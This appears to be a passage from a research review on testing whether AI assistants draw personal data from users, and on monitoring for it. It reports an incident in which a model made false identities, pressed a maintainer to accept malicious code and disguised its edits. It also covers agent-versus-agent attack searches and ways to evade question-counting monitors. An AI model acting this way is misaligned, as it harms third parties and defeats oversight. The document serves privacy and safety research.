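Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In the investment version, they believed they were testing a new platform and divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. Two-thirds then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, and the rest read a set of cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one of the funds. Afterwards, participants divided the money again and chose whether to stake a small bonus on their decision.

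The model's system prompt always included a covert goal of moving the person towards one side. For half of the people who chatted with it, the prompt also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, it told the model not to deceive them or make things up. Another language model then searched the replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

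Replies contained at least one tactic 30.3% of the time when the prompt asked for tactics and 8.8% of the time when it didn't. Yet the two versions often had similar effects on people. In the investment experiments, both changed more minds than the cards and persuaded more people to stake their bonus. The version told to manipulate did significantly better than the other only at strengthening views people already held. In the supplement experiments, the version told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening those views. Results from India differed from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country is a poor guide to another.

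People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds. This doesn't establish that such appeals backfire, because the researchers didn't assign tactics at random. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The study measured changes in belief and actions such as signing a petition, donating, investing or ordering a trial of a supplement, but not disclosure. Its list of tactics would also miss most elicitation, because an assistant that asks for a date of birth in passing doesn't frighten, shame or hurry the user.

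The control group was given cards and had nobody to talk to, so the study also can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of having a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model may have done well on investments partly because talking helped people engage with the details. People also reveal a lot in ordinary conversations with chatbots, so a test of disclosure needs a control group that talks to an honest assistant.

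### Designing a test of disclosure

Suppose each participant receives a folder about an invented person who is moving to a new city, and asks an assistant to plan that person's monthly budget. The folder lists the person's income, rent, debts, employer's name and date of birth, along with a six-digit code. The budget requires only the income, rent and debts. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one version of the assistant, called an arm.

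| Arm | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Benign | Asks only for what the budget requires |
| Direct | Also asks for the employer, date of birth and code, without giving a reason |
| Reason | Gives an invented reason for those three questions |
| Authority | Asks them on behalf of a named institution |
| Order | Works up to them through easier personal questions |
| Bundle | Puts them in the same message as questions the budget requires |
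| Rapport | Is sympathetic and discloses something about itself before asking |
| Combined | Uses all five devices |

The difference between the benign and direct arms shows how much people disclose just because the assistant asks. Comparing each device with the direct arm shows what that device adds. The bundle arm would fill a gap in the research, because none of the experiments on bundling compared a sensitive question among ordinary ones with the same question by itself. The combined arm is necessary because devices can interfere with each other. For example, users may be less likely to see an assistant as a friend if it speaks for a tax office.

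Apart from the device, the arms should be as similar as possible, with the same model asking for the same facts the same number of times. The sympathetic chatbot in the 502-person trial, by contrast, differed in several ways at once.

The researchers can check every answer against the facts in the folder without learning anybody's real secrets. The main outcome could be the share of people who give the correct code, and the researchers would count false answers separately.

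People have little reason to protect planted facts about an invented person. The experiments on Scharff's interviewing technique had the same problem. One remedy is to tell participants that the code unlocks a £3 bonus after the session and that anyone who knows it can claim the money. The researchers would pay everyone the bonus in the end. The warning would make people more careful, but equally so in every arm, so the comparisons would still be fair.

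Even a valuable code isn't much like a person's own illness or debts, so a smaller second trial could ask for minor real details, such as the participant's age. Software could check each answer against the recruitment platform's record and keep only whether it matched, much as the Indiana phishing experiment checked passwords without storing them.

The analysis should count every participant in the arm they were assigned to. Someone who closes the window after an intrusive question counts as not having disclosed the code, and someone whose assistant failed to use its assigned device still counts towards that device's results. Leaving out people who refused an earlier request, as the bank chatbot experiment did, can make a useless device look effective. Researchers can also report results for just the conversations in which the device appeared, but only as a supplement.

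### How many people it takes

Suppose 20% of people in the direct arm give the correct code, and the researchers want to be able to detect a device that raises this to 30%. The usual approach is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and to want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. The 80% is called the test's power. The number of people required in each arm is then approximately:

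(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two groups' results would vary by chance. The final term is the square of the difference, so small effects take many more people to detect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 people per arm.

The 502-person trial had only 40 to 45 people per chatbot, so a rate of 20% would have to rise to about 48% for the increase to have the same chance of being detected.

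Eight arms of 290 people make 2,320, which is still too few. The design involves seven comparisons (direct with benign, and each of the other six arms with direct), and each could produce a false positive. Dividing the 5% risk among the seven raises the requirement to about 460 people per arm, or nearly 3,700 in total.

Early dropouts further increase the number of participants needed. If a fifth of each arm quits before the assistant asks for the code, disclosure rates of 20% and 30% become 16% and 24%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 390 people per arm, even with only one comparison.

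A smaller study could switch each device on or off at random for every participant, so that about half the sample meets each one. Roughly 580 people could then be enough to test all five devices. However, this assumes that no device alters the effect of another, which the combined arm is meant to test.

The assumed 20% also has to be realistic. Chatbot users in earlier trials answered most questions, and an elicitation technique can't add much when nearly everybody already answers. Researchers could run a small pilot with several facts and different bonuses, then choose the facts that people usually protect when the assistant asks directly.

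### Whether a model can play the user

A trial with 3,700 people is slow and expensive. Simulated users, which are language models that play the person being questioned, could replace the human participants only if the same elicitation techniques had similar effects on both.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 60 requests for a negative opinion about a real institution. Some conversations contained only that request, while others began with an excessive version that asked the model to rank every institution of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Each model received each request ten times in each condition. The table shows how often five of the models complied.

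| Model | Asked directly | After the excessive request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The change for GPT-5 mini could be chance, but the others are statistically significant. In the original zoo experiment, the excessive request raised people's compliance from 17% to 50%. A tester who simulated the user with Opus 5 might conclude that door-in-the-face works, while one who used Gemini 3.1 Pro would conclude that it backfires badly. Only the Opus 5 result resembles the human one, and a tester couldn't know that without already having the human result.

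Jordan chose the requests partly because Opus 5 sometimes refused them. That choice can't explain the contrast, because Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with the direct requests about as often.

All nine models also became less compliant after answering a harmless question on the same topic. Opus 5's compliance rate fell from 29.3% to 10.8%. In Palo Alto, by contrast, compliance was about the same after an earlier call that asked for nothing. Most conversations with an assistant begin with a harmless question, so this reaction could distort almost any simulated test of elicitation.

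These results are only suggestive, because the models were answering as themselves and nobody had told them to play a person. Their refusals presumably come from safety training, whereas people refuse because they are busy or suspicious. A model given a character to play might behave differently.

In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models characters and had them repeat classic experiments, including Freedman and Fraser's soap survey. Ordinary simulated people rarely agreed to the home visit, and a small earlier request made no significant difference. When interviewed, they mentioned privacy and security. A more elaborate version, with moods, personalities and a self-image, came much closer to the human result. Of these simulated people, 55.6% of those who had carried out the small request agreed to the visit, compared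 with 52.8% of the women in the original experiment.

This match is less impressive than it looks. Dong and colleagues divided 36 simulated people into four groups, so each group presumably had nine, whereas Freedman and Fraser had 36 women in each. The experiment is also famous, so the underlying model's training data probably included descriptions of it. In a simulation of cognitive dissonance, the researchers reproduced the human result by changing the prompts and adding a system of values, which is possible only when the human result is already known.

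It can also reproduce mistakes. If simulated people were adjusted to show that free choice changes opinions, they would match the textbooks but not the real people in the 39-laboratory replication. The abstract of the paper by Dong and colleagues presents the system as an alternative to human participants, but the ethics statement describes it as a complement to existing methods, not a replacement, which is the more defensible position.

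Testers may learn more from the failure of the ordinary simulated people than from the success of the elaborate ones. If plain models are more guarded about privacy than real people, an assistant tested on them will look safer than it is.

### What a search between agents finds

Models can also search for new strategies instead of testing old ones. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) set up conversations in which one software agent held somebody's private information and another tried to get it. A language model studied the most successful attempts and rewrote the attacker's instructions, then repeated the process for the defender. The researchers scored leaks by how soon they happened, with 100% meaning the defender revealed all the private information in its first action.

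The score was 3.4% with simple requests. It rose to 76.0% after the search found that the attacker could falsely claim to have consent and say the matter was urgent. Requiring the person's own confirmation reduced it to 2.5%. The attacker then learned to send a message in that person's name from its own account, and the score rose to 42.2%. Stricter identity checks lowered it to 7.1%.

Zhang and Yang note that this impersonation would never work on human users, who would see that the message came from the wrong account. The search had found a weakness in language models. A search improves whatever tactics work on its simulated victims, so a more thorough search may rely more on habits that people don't have.

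The method is more useful for protecting an assistant that already holds a user's information. In a small test with a real email account, an agent using GPT-5.1 accepted the impersonation in three of five attempts. In the basic test, giving the defender a larger model cut the leak score from 31.2% to 16.5%, but giving the attacker the larger model hardly changed it.

Simulated users are still a reasonable way to test whether an assistant asks for information at all and whether it accepts a refusal, but these results also need checking against conversations with people. In the DeepMind study, the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the simulated participants interacted differently.

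### When nobody tells the model to deceive

In every arm of the budget trial except the benign one, an operator has given the assistant a hidden aim. Testers should also try scenarios without instructions to deceive, because an agent in the 2026 test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive a stranger without being told to.

AISI was testing whether models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity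 to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the models not to use social engineering. They had open internet access, and AISI had switched off their filters against cyber misuse, as it usually did for such tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. The fault explains only part of this, because the behaviour also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

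An equivalent test for elicitation could tell an assistant to complete a customer profile while helping a user with a budget, without saying how to justify its questions. If the user asks why it needs an employer's name, an honest assistant would mention the profile. An assistant that says the budget requires the name has invented a pretext on its own. Testers could then repeat the scenario with an added instruction never to mislead the user. Operators would have an easy remedy if this stopped the false reasons, but a more serious problem if it didn't.

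Such behaviour may be rare enough that finding it takes many runs. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its limits in one of 35 runs. At that rate, a tester who tried 20 runs would probably see nothing, and would need about 100 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The model may also suspect that it is being tested. AISI later recreated the incident in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

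This suggests that asking a model whether it would mislead a user is a poor substitute for watching what it does. It also makes it risky to excuse bad behaviour because the model seemed to treat the scenario as involving no real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such behaviour as important evidence.

Tests of open-ended scenarios like the customer profile should start with simulated users, despite their limitations. A model that makes up its own reasons for asking personal questions might tell a real participant something distressing that no ethics committee had approved.

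### Consent, debriefing and stopping

Researchers can't tell participants beforehand that the assistant will try to extract a code, because that kind of warning makes people suspicious. They can truthfully say that the assistant is experimental and that they won't disclose part of the study's purpose until the end. They can also ask participants to use only the facts in the folder, which protects their real information and sounds like an ordinary rule of the exercise. Participants should receive full payment even if they quit, since otherwise some will put up with intrusive questions for the money.

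Some participants will reveal real information anyway. A person planning an invented budget may start talking about their own divorce. Software can record which planted facts appear in a conversation and remove other personal details before a researcher reads it.

The DeepMind study involved a good deal of deception, including invented charities, funds and supplements. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised it. Participants were debriefed with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. A quiz would be especially useful after a test of elicitation, because some people will have believed the assistant's invented reasons for asking, and someone who leaves thinking that making a budget requires a date of birth is more vulnerable than before.

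Before explaining the study's purpose, the researchers should ask participants why they thought the assistant wanted each fact and how many facts they had given away. Comparing these estimates with the transcripts would show whether assistant users underestimate how much they disclose, as the informants interviewed with Scharff's technique did.

Participants should be able to withdraw their data once they know what the study was about. Withdrawals could bias the result, however, because the people who disclosed the most may be the most likely to withdraw. The researchers can delete the data but keep a count of withdrawals in each arm, then calculate the result twice, first assuming that everyone who withdrew gave the code and then that none of them did. If ten of 290 people withdraw, the two rates will differ by about 3.4 percentage points.

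Stopping rules should cover single conversations as well as the whole trial. The assistant could stop asking for a fact after two refusals, and staff could end any conversation in which a participant becomes upset or starts typing a real account number. The researchers should suspend an arm if its assistant makes threats or claims that the committee hasn't approved.

A person or a program therefore has to monitor the conversations as they happen. The unauthorised activity at AISI lasted from 25 to 28 July, until general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff contained it within about an hour of discovery. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block such actions during a test, and tighter controls on internet access. An assistant that plans budgets for a trial doesn't need internet access.

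The researchers should also decide in advance how many people to recruit. If they check the results five times and stop as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% threshold, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%. A separate committee can review complaints and distressed participants throughout the trial without seeing which device is performing better.

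## Monitoring assistant dialogue

Researchers running a trial know the assistant's aim because they wrote its instructions, but anyone observing assistants in ordinary use has to infer it, mostly from the conversations. A monitor is a system that reads conversations and flags those that may contain elicitation, and what it can read depends on who runs it.

| Who runs the monitor | Questions and answers | System prompt | Earlier sessions |
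|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes, if the model runs on its servers | Yes, if the model runs on its servers | Only if it keeps them or the operator resends them |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps them |
| User's own device | Yes | No | Yes, if it keeps a copy |

The operator can see the most, but may be hiding the assistant's aim. The provider can compare assistants across thousands of operators, but it sees nothing when an operator downloads a free model and runs it elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues ran their chatbots on their university's machines, so the companies that made the models had no way to notice.

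Software on the user's device can't read the system prompt, but it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a cartoon dog beside the chat barks when a separate model detects one of five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Drawing out personal information isn't one of the five. The prototype sent the text to the researchers' server, but the team chose a freely available model so that a later version could run on the user's device.

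Checking system prompts takes less work than reading conversations, because one prompt governs every conversation with that assistant, and it doesn't expose users. In their trial, Zhan and colleagues used prompts that openly instructed the chatbots to collect personal data, so a reviewer would have caught the instructions. The researchers recommend such audits for platforms that host other people's chatbots, and cite research that found OpenAI struggled to enforce privacy policies in its own store. But an operator can instruct an assistant to ask for an employer's name without saying why, and text planted by an outsider never appears in the operator's prompt, so someone still has to look at the conversations.

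### Four signals

The evidence on human and chatbot askers suggests four signs to monitor for. The most useful is a question the assistant doesn't need to ask to do its task. Users notice such questions, and software can learn to notice them too. *CAPID* (2026) reports training a small model to judge whether the personal details in a user's question were relevant to answering it, which raised the model's accuracy from 0.51 to 0.93. A monitor would have to judge the assistant's questions instead. That seems no harder, but the result doesn't establish it.

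Another signal is asking again after a refusal. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, some chatbots asked where a participant lived and then pressed for the city or area. Many refusals were partial, and a monitor that detects only outright refusals would miss them. For example, one participant said they came from Europe but wouldn't name the country, and another gave an age range of 21 to 25.

Increasingly sensitive questions are weaker evidence, since honest askers also tend to start with easy questions. They are more informative when the later questions also have little to do with the task, as when Zhang and colleagues' chatbot moved from asking about weekend plans to asking about the user's occupation.

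The last signal is an assistant collecting more personal data over many turns than the task requires. Counting its requests might catch much of this. In 84.9% of conversations with Zhan and colleagues' benign chatbots, the chatbot rarely asked for personal data, while the three data-seeking kinds all asked much more often, at similar rates. A count would therefore have distinguished the sympathetic chatbot from the benign one, although participants' ratings of trust and relevance did not.

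An operator who knew that a monitor was counting the assistant's questions could get around it. Zhang and colleagues instructed their chatbot not to keep asking for sensitive information directly, and an assistant can also draw out information without a question by stating a wrong assumption that the user corrects. A monitor should therefore count the personal details users disclose as well as the questions the assistant asks.

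### A tally, turn by turn

Many filters check one message at a time. *The Imitation Game* (2025), a paper on chat-based crime, points out that such filters can't detect an attack spread over a series of harmless-looking messages.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a ten-week plan to prepare for a first 10 km race. A monitor adds one point whenever the assistant asks for information that the plan doesn't need, that the user has already refused to give, or that is more sensitive than anything it asked for before. It also adds a point whenever the assistant asks for another identifying detail after the user has already given two. The monitor raises an alarm at five points.

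| Turn | The assistant asks for | The user's response | Signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance run each week | 6 km | None | 0 |
| 2 | Age and any injuries | 41, with a sore knee | More sensitive | 1 |
| 3 | Home town, to allow for hills | Would rather not say | Not needed | 2 |
| 4 | The park where the user runs | Names the park | Not needed, already refused | 4 |
| 5 | Employer, to fit runs around work | Names the employer | Not needed, third identifying detail | 6 |

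The plan depends on whether the route is hilly and when the user is free, not on the name of a town, park or employer. Asking for the park counts as a repeat because the user has just withheld their location. If the monitor checks each question before the user sees it, the alarm comes before the user can name their employer. By then the assistant has the user's age and regular park, and adding an employer might be enough to identify the user.

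A filter that judged each message alone would classify all five questions as ordinary. If it were also given the task, it could score the questions in turns 3, 4 and 5 at one point each, but catching any of them would require an alarm threshold of one point, which would flag every assistant that ever asked one unnecessary question. The filter couldn't detect rising sensitivity, which requires comparing a question with earlier ones, or accumulation, which requires adding up scores across questions.

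*Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* (2026) proposes a similar approach for fraud against older people. Its model rescores the conversation after each turn, using everything said so far, but it was trained on artificial conversations.

The points and the threshold in the example are arbitrary, and the designers of a real monitor would need to set them using conversations that people had already judged. A total that can only rise also penalises long conversations, since even an honest assistant will ask a few unnecessary questions in two hours. But resetting the total each session would miss information the assistant remembers from earlier ones. If the user had mentioned their town in March, an assistant with a memory would not need to ask for it in June, and the new total would leave it out.

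### Recognising personal data

The monitor must recognise personal data before it can keep a tally. Zhan and colleagues tested two tools for this on 60 of their conversations, with 1,612 turns and 103 categories of information. NuExtract, a language model trained to extract facts from text, agreed with a human coder at a kappa of 0.818. Microsoft's Presidio, an older tool based largely on fixed patterns and rules, scored 0.32.

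Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction matters when one answer is much more common than the others. *REDACT* (2026), a test of personal-data detectors, reports that judges agreed 90.5% of the time on how sensitive each item was, but with a kappa of only 0.25. This implies that chance alone would produce about 87.3% agreement, presumably because most items had the same label. The low kappa is a problem for a monitor that relies on rising sensitivity, because it needs consistent sensitivity ratings.

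NuExtract's score of 0.818 is good, but it measures agreement with one person's coding. The researchers needed the tool only to compare groups of chatbots, so an error that affected every group equally would have mattered little. A monitor can tolerate less error because it has to decide whether to raise an alarm about a single conversation.

Recall is the share of the personal data that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. In *REDACT*, Presidio had a recall of 0.07 on highly sensitive data, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found only 2% of details that people gave in part, as many reluctant users do.

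The same tool can also flag far too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio had a recall of 0.747 but a precision of only 0.254 on conversations from mathematics tutoring. About three in four of its flags were wrong, largely because it mistook mathematical notation for identifying details. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that a small OpenAI model for filtering personal data had a precision of 0.619 and a recall of 0.627 on 100 artificial examples. Dates caused 44.5% of its false flags. Models of this size could run on a user's device, which is the most private way to monitor conversations, but for now they may also be the least accurate monitors.

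Even a perfect detector of personal data would not detect elicitation, because people also volunteer a great deal to honest assistants.

### Detectors of social engineering

Other researchers have tried to detect the deception itself. For *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (2024), an early attempt, Ai, Kumarage and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,400 conversations in which a stranger approaches someone on LinkedIn, posing for example as a recruiter or a journalist. In some, the stranger has a malicious reason for wanting sensitive information. Three people judged whether the stranger's intent was malicious in each of 400 conversations. Their agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.63, so people also found some cases hard.

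The team's detector first looked for messages requesting sensitive information, then compared each with similar exchanges from known cases, and finally passed the results to a language model that judged the whole conversation. On 360 test conversations, it scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. GPT-4 scored 0.78 with two worked examples but without the extra stages, a gap small enough to be chance. The staged version had a clearer advantage in prompt length, using 61.5% less text.

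The detector scored 0.74 after only five messages. That is encouraging, but the simulated attackers usually began asking for sensitive information early, and an assistant that people use every day can wait longer before asking.

Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, simulated 1,350 more conversations, 900 of them malicious, and gave the targets different personalities. Their detector's accuracy was 0.813, compared with 0.680 for a version of the earlier one, but its input included the target's personality, which a real monitor would rarely have. Failed attacks were comparatively easy to detect because the attackers fell back on repeated, open requests. Attackers who gradually built trust without yet getting the information were harder to catch. A monitor for assistants would probably also catch a pushy chatbot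 more easily than a sympathetic one.

In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could protect someone looking for a home to rent. The models read 300 artificial conversations, 240 of them scams and 60 honest, a few messages at a time. At each point they could let the conversation continue, advise the renter to verify something, warn the renter, or stop.

| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened in honest cases |
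|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |

Llama intervened more often in honest conversations than in scams, so a warning from it was evidence that a conversation was honest. It also reacted to 32.5% of scams that used typically suspicious wording, but to only 17.5% of the same scams in neutral wording. A polite question from an assistant in the middle of a task contains little suspicious wording for such a model to react to.

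The best result is impressive, and today's strongest models are newer than any of the five. But the models often intervened for the wrong reason. GPT-4o intervened in 133 scams and identified the actual problem in only 82 of them. If a person has to check the alarm, a wrong explanation leads them to look for the wrong thing.

Tests on real conversations are rare. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) evaluated a detector on 1,115 conversations between banks and their customers. The detector updated its prediction at each turn and identified, with 84.41% accuracy, which of six broad tactics a scammer had used. However, the scammer wasn't in these conversations, so the detector relied on what the customer told the bank, often after the money had gone.

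None of these tests used conversations in which a user asks an assistant for help and the assistant collects more information than it needs. In the simulated tests, a language model usually played the victim as well as the attacker, and Ai and colleagues instructed their victim model to be too gullible and trusting. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a monitor would catch an assistant questioning a real user.

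### A million conversations

A monitor can catch most real cases, rarely flag other conversations, and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an assistant elicits personal information in 100 out of a million conversations, and a monitor catches 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 95 real cases but also flags 9,999 other conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms are real. At five minutes each, reviewing all of the roughly 10,100 alarms would take about 840 hours.

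Catching all 100 cases would hardly improve the proportion. Reducing false alarms does much more.

| Honest conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real cases found | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

The figure of 100 cases is invented, because nobody knows how common elicitation by assistants is. If there were 10,000 cases instead, nearly half of the alarms would be real even at the 1% rate.

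*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares personal-data detectors after adjusting each to wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection. Social engineering detectors haven't been through a comparable test. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate of 1.7% comes from one wrongly flagged conversation out of 60 honest ones, and the margin of error runs from 0% to 5%. Over a million honest conversations, that could mean anywhere from no false alarms to 50,000. To be reasonably sure that a monitor's rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 honest conversations without a false alarm.

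A second, more careful model could recheck each alarm. If it also caught 95% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, about 190 alarms would remain, 90 of them real. This assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake the same honest questions for elicitation, the second check will remove few false alarms.

Grouping the alarms by assistant may work better. Suppose all 100 cases came from one chatbot that held 200 of the million conversations. The monitor would flag about 96 of those 200 conversations, compared with an average of two for an honest chatbot with the same number. Most individual alarms would still be false, but the dishonest chatbot would be easy to find. A provider or a platform that hosts many chatbots could group alarms this way, but software on one user's device could not. Grouping also wouldn't help much against planted text that misdirects many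 honest assistants once or twice each.

### Assistants with good reason to ask

Grouping could also flag the wrong assistants. A clinic's intake assistant, which collects a patient's details before an appointment, might ask about age, medicines, alcohol, pregnancy and mental health. Its questions would get more sensitive, and the answers would accumulate quickly. If a patient won't say which medicines they take, the assistant may ask again because some combinations are dangerous. It would show every signal in the race example except asking for information it doesn't need.

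Fraud prevention can look even more like fraud. In a sample conversation from Ma and colleagues, a bank employee calls a customer about a suspicious payment and begins, as an impostor would, by asking for the customer's full name and the last four digits of the account number.

A monitor with an overall false-alarm rate of 1% can still have a much higher rate for some kinds of conversation. If 5,000 of a million conversations are legitimate medical intake and the monitor flags 40% of them, they account for 2,000 of the roughly 10,000 false alarms. The operator of the intake service would soon ask for an exemption, which would give people collecting medical data under a pretext a reason to pose as an intake service.

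A better solution is for operators to declare in advance which details an assistant needs and why, so that the monitor can compare the assistant's questions with the list. The clinic's list would include medicines and allergies but not the name of the patient's bank. Such a list would apply contextual integrity by recording what information the setting calls for. A dishonest operator would declare too much, so an independent reviewer would have to check each list, but only once per assistant. Comparing two clinics' lists would quickly show whether one asked for much more than the other.

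### The privacy cost

Monitoring for privacy violations means reading private conversations. In a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82% of participants rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. In the example of a million conversations, human reviewers would read about 9,999 honest conversations to find 95 real cases. Many of the honest ones would be about health or debt, because assistants have good reason to ask personal questions about those subjects.

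Removing names from conversations before a reviewer reads them only partly protects users' privacy. Zhan and colleagues considered publishing their participants' conversations, with consent, but found they couldn't reliably anonymize them. A dated career history, for instance, can identify someone even after their name is removed. This difficulty probably helps explain why so many detectors are trained and tested on artificial conversations.

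The tally is itself a privacy risk. A monitor that records everything a user has told an assistant over a year builds the profile it is supposed to prevent, and a thief could steal that profile or a court could order its release. But the monitor doesn't need the actual answers. In the race example, it needs to record that the user named a park, but not which one. It could store only the kinds of information the user gave and delete even those records after a set time.

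Reading only the assistant's side of the conversation would also expose less personal information. A monitor with a short description of the task could still judge whether the task needed each question. But assistants often repeat what users tell them ("since you're 41 and have a sore knee"), so the monitor would often still see personal details. Running the monitor on the user's device avoids sending the conversation to another company, but detection is weaker and the monitor can't see other people's conversations.

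### Responding without blocking

When fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, automatic blocking would interrupt about a hundred honest conversations for every dishonest one. An automatic response should therefore do little harm when it is wrong, and suspending a chatbot can wait until a person has examined a whole group of alarms.

One mild response is to show the user why the assistant is asking. Under the question about the employer, the monitor could add a note that the training plan depends on working hours, not on where the user works. If the user then gives only the hours, an honest assistant can still write the plan. The reason should come from the monitor or the operator's declared list, because an assistant that explains its own question can invent a pretext.

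The software could also enforce a user's refusal by removing any later request for the same detail, unless the operator has declared a safety reason to repeat it. It could suggest a less precise answer, such as an age range instead of a date of birth. It also seems feasible to replace personal details with stand-ins when the task doesn't depend on the real ones. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a test of 1,124 messages in which a tool of this kind kept all the known personal data from reaching the model.

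Two recent trials suggest that alerts during a conversation can help people resist manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a manipulative chatbot. People who saw alerts they could dismiss followed 53.7% of its slanted suggestions, while people without alerts followed 71.7%. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that named the tactics and hidden aims of an AI giving advice. Among 488 people, those with the interface shifted their beliefs towards the AI's aim 78% less than those without it. Neither trial measured whether people disclosed less. Everyone in both trials talked to a manipulative AI, so the results don't show how much false alerts would damage trust in an honest one.

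How an alert presents information also matters. Smith and colleagues first tested their interface on 12 people. It had a panel beside the chat that kept a running count of every tactic detected. Participants rarely used the panel, and some found the amount of information overwhelming. They preferred short labels under the relevant messages. A monitor for assistant dialogue should probably keep its tally in the background and show only a line under any question the user should think twice about answering.
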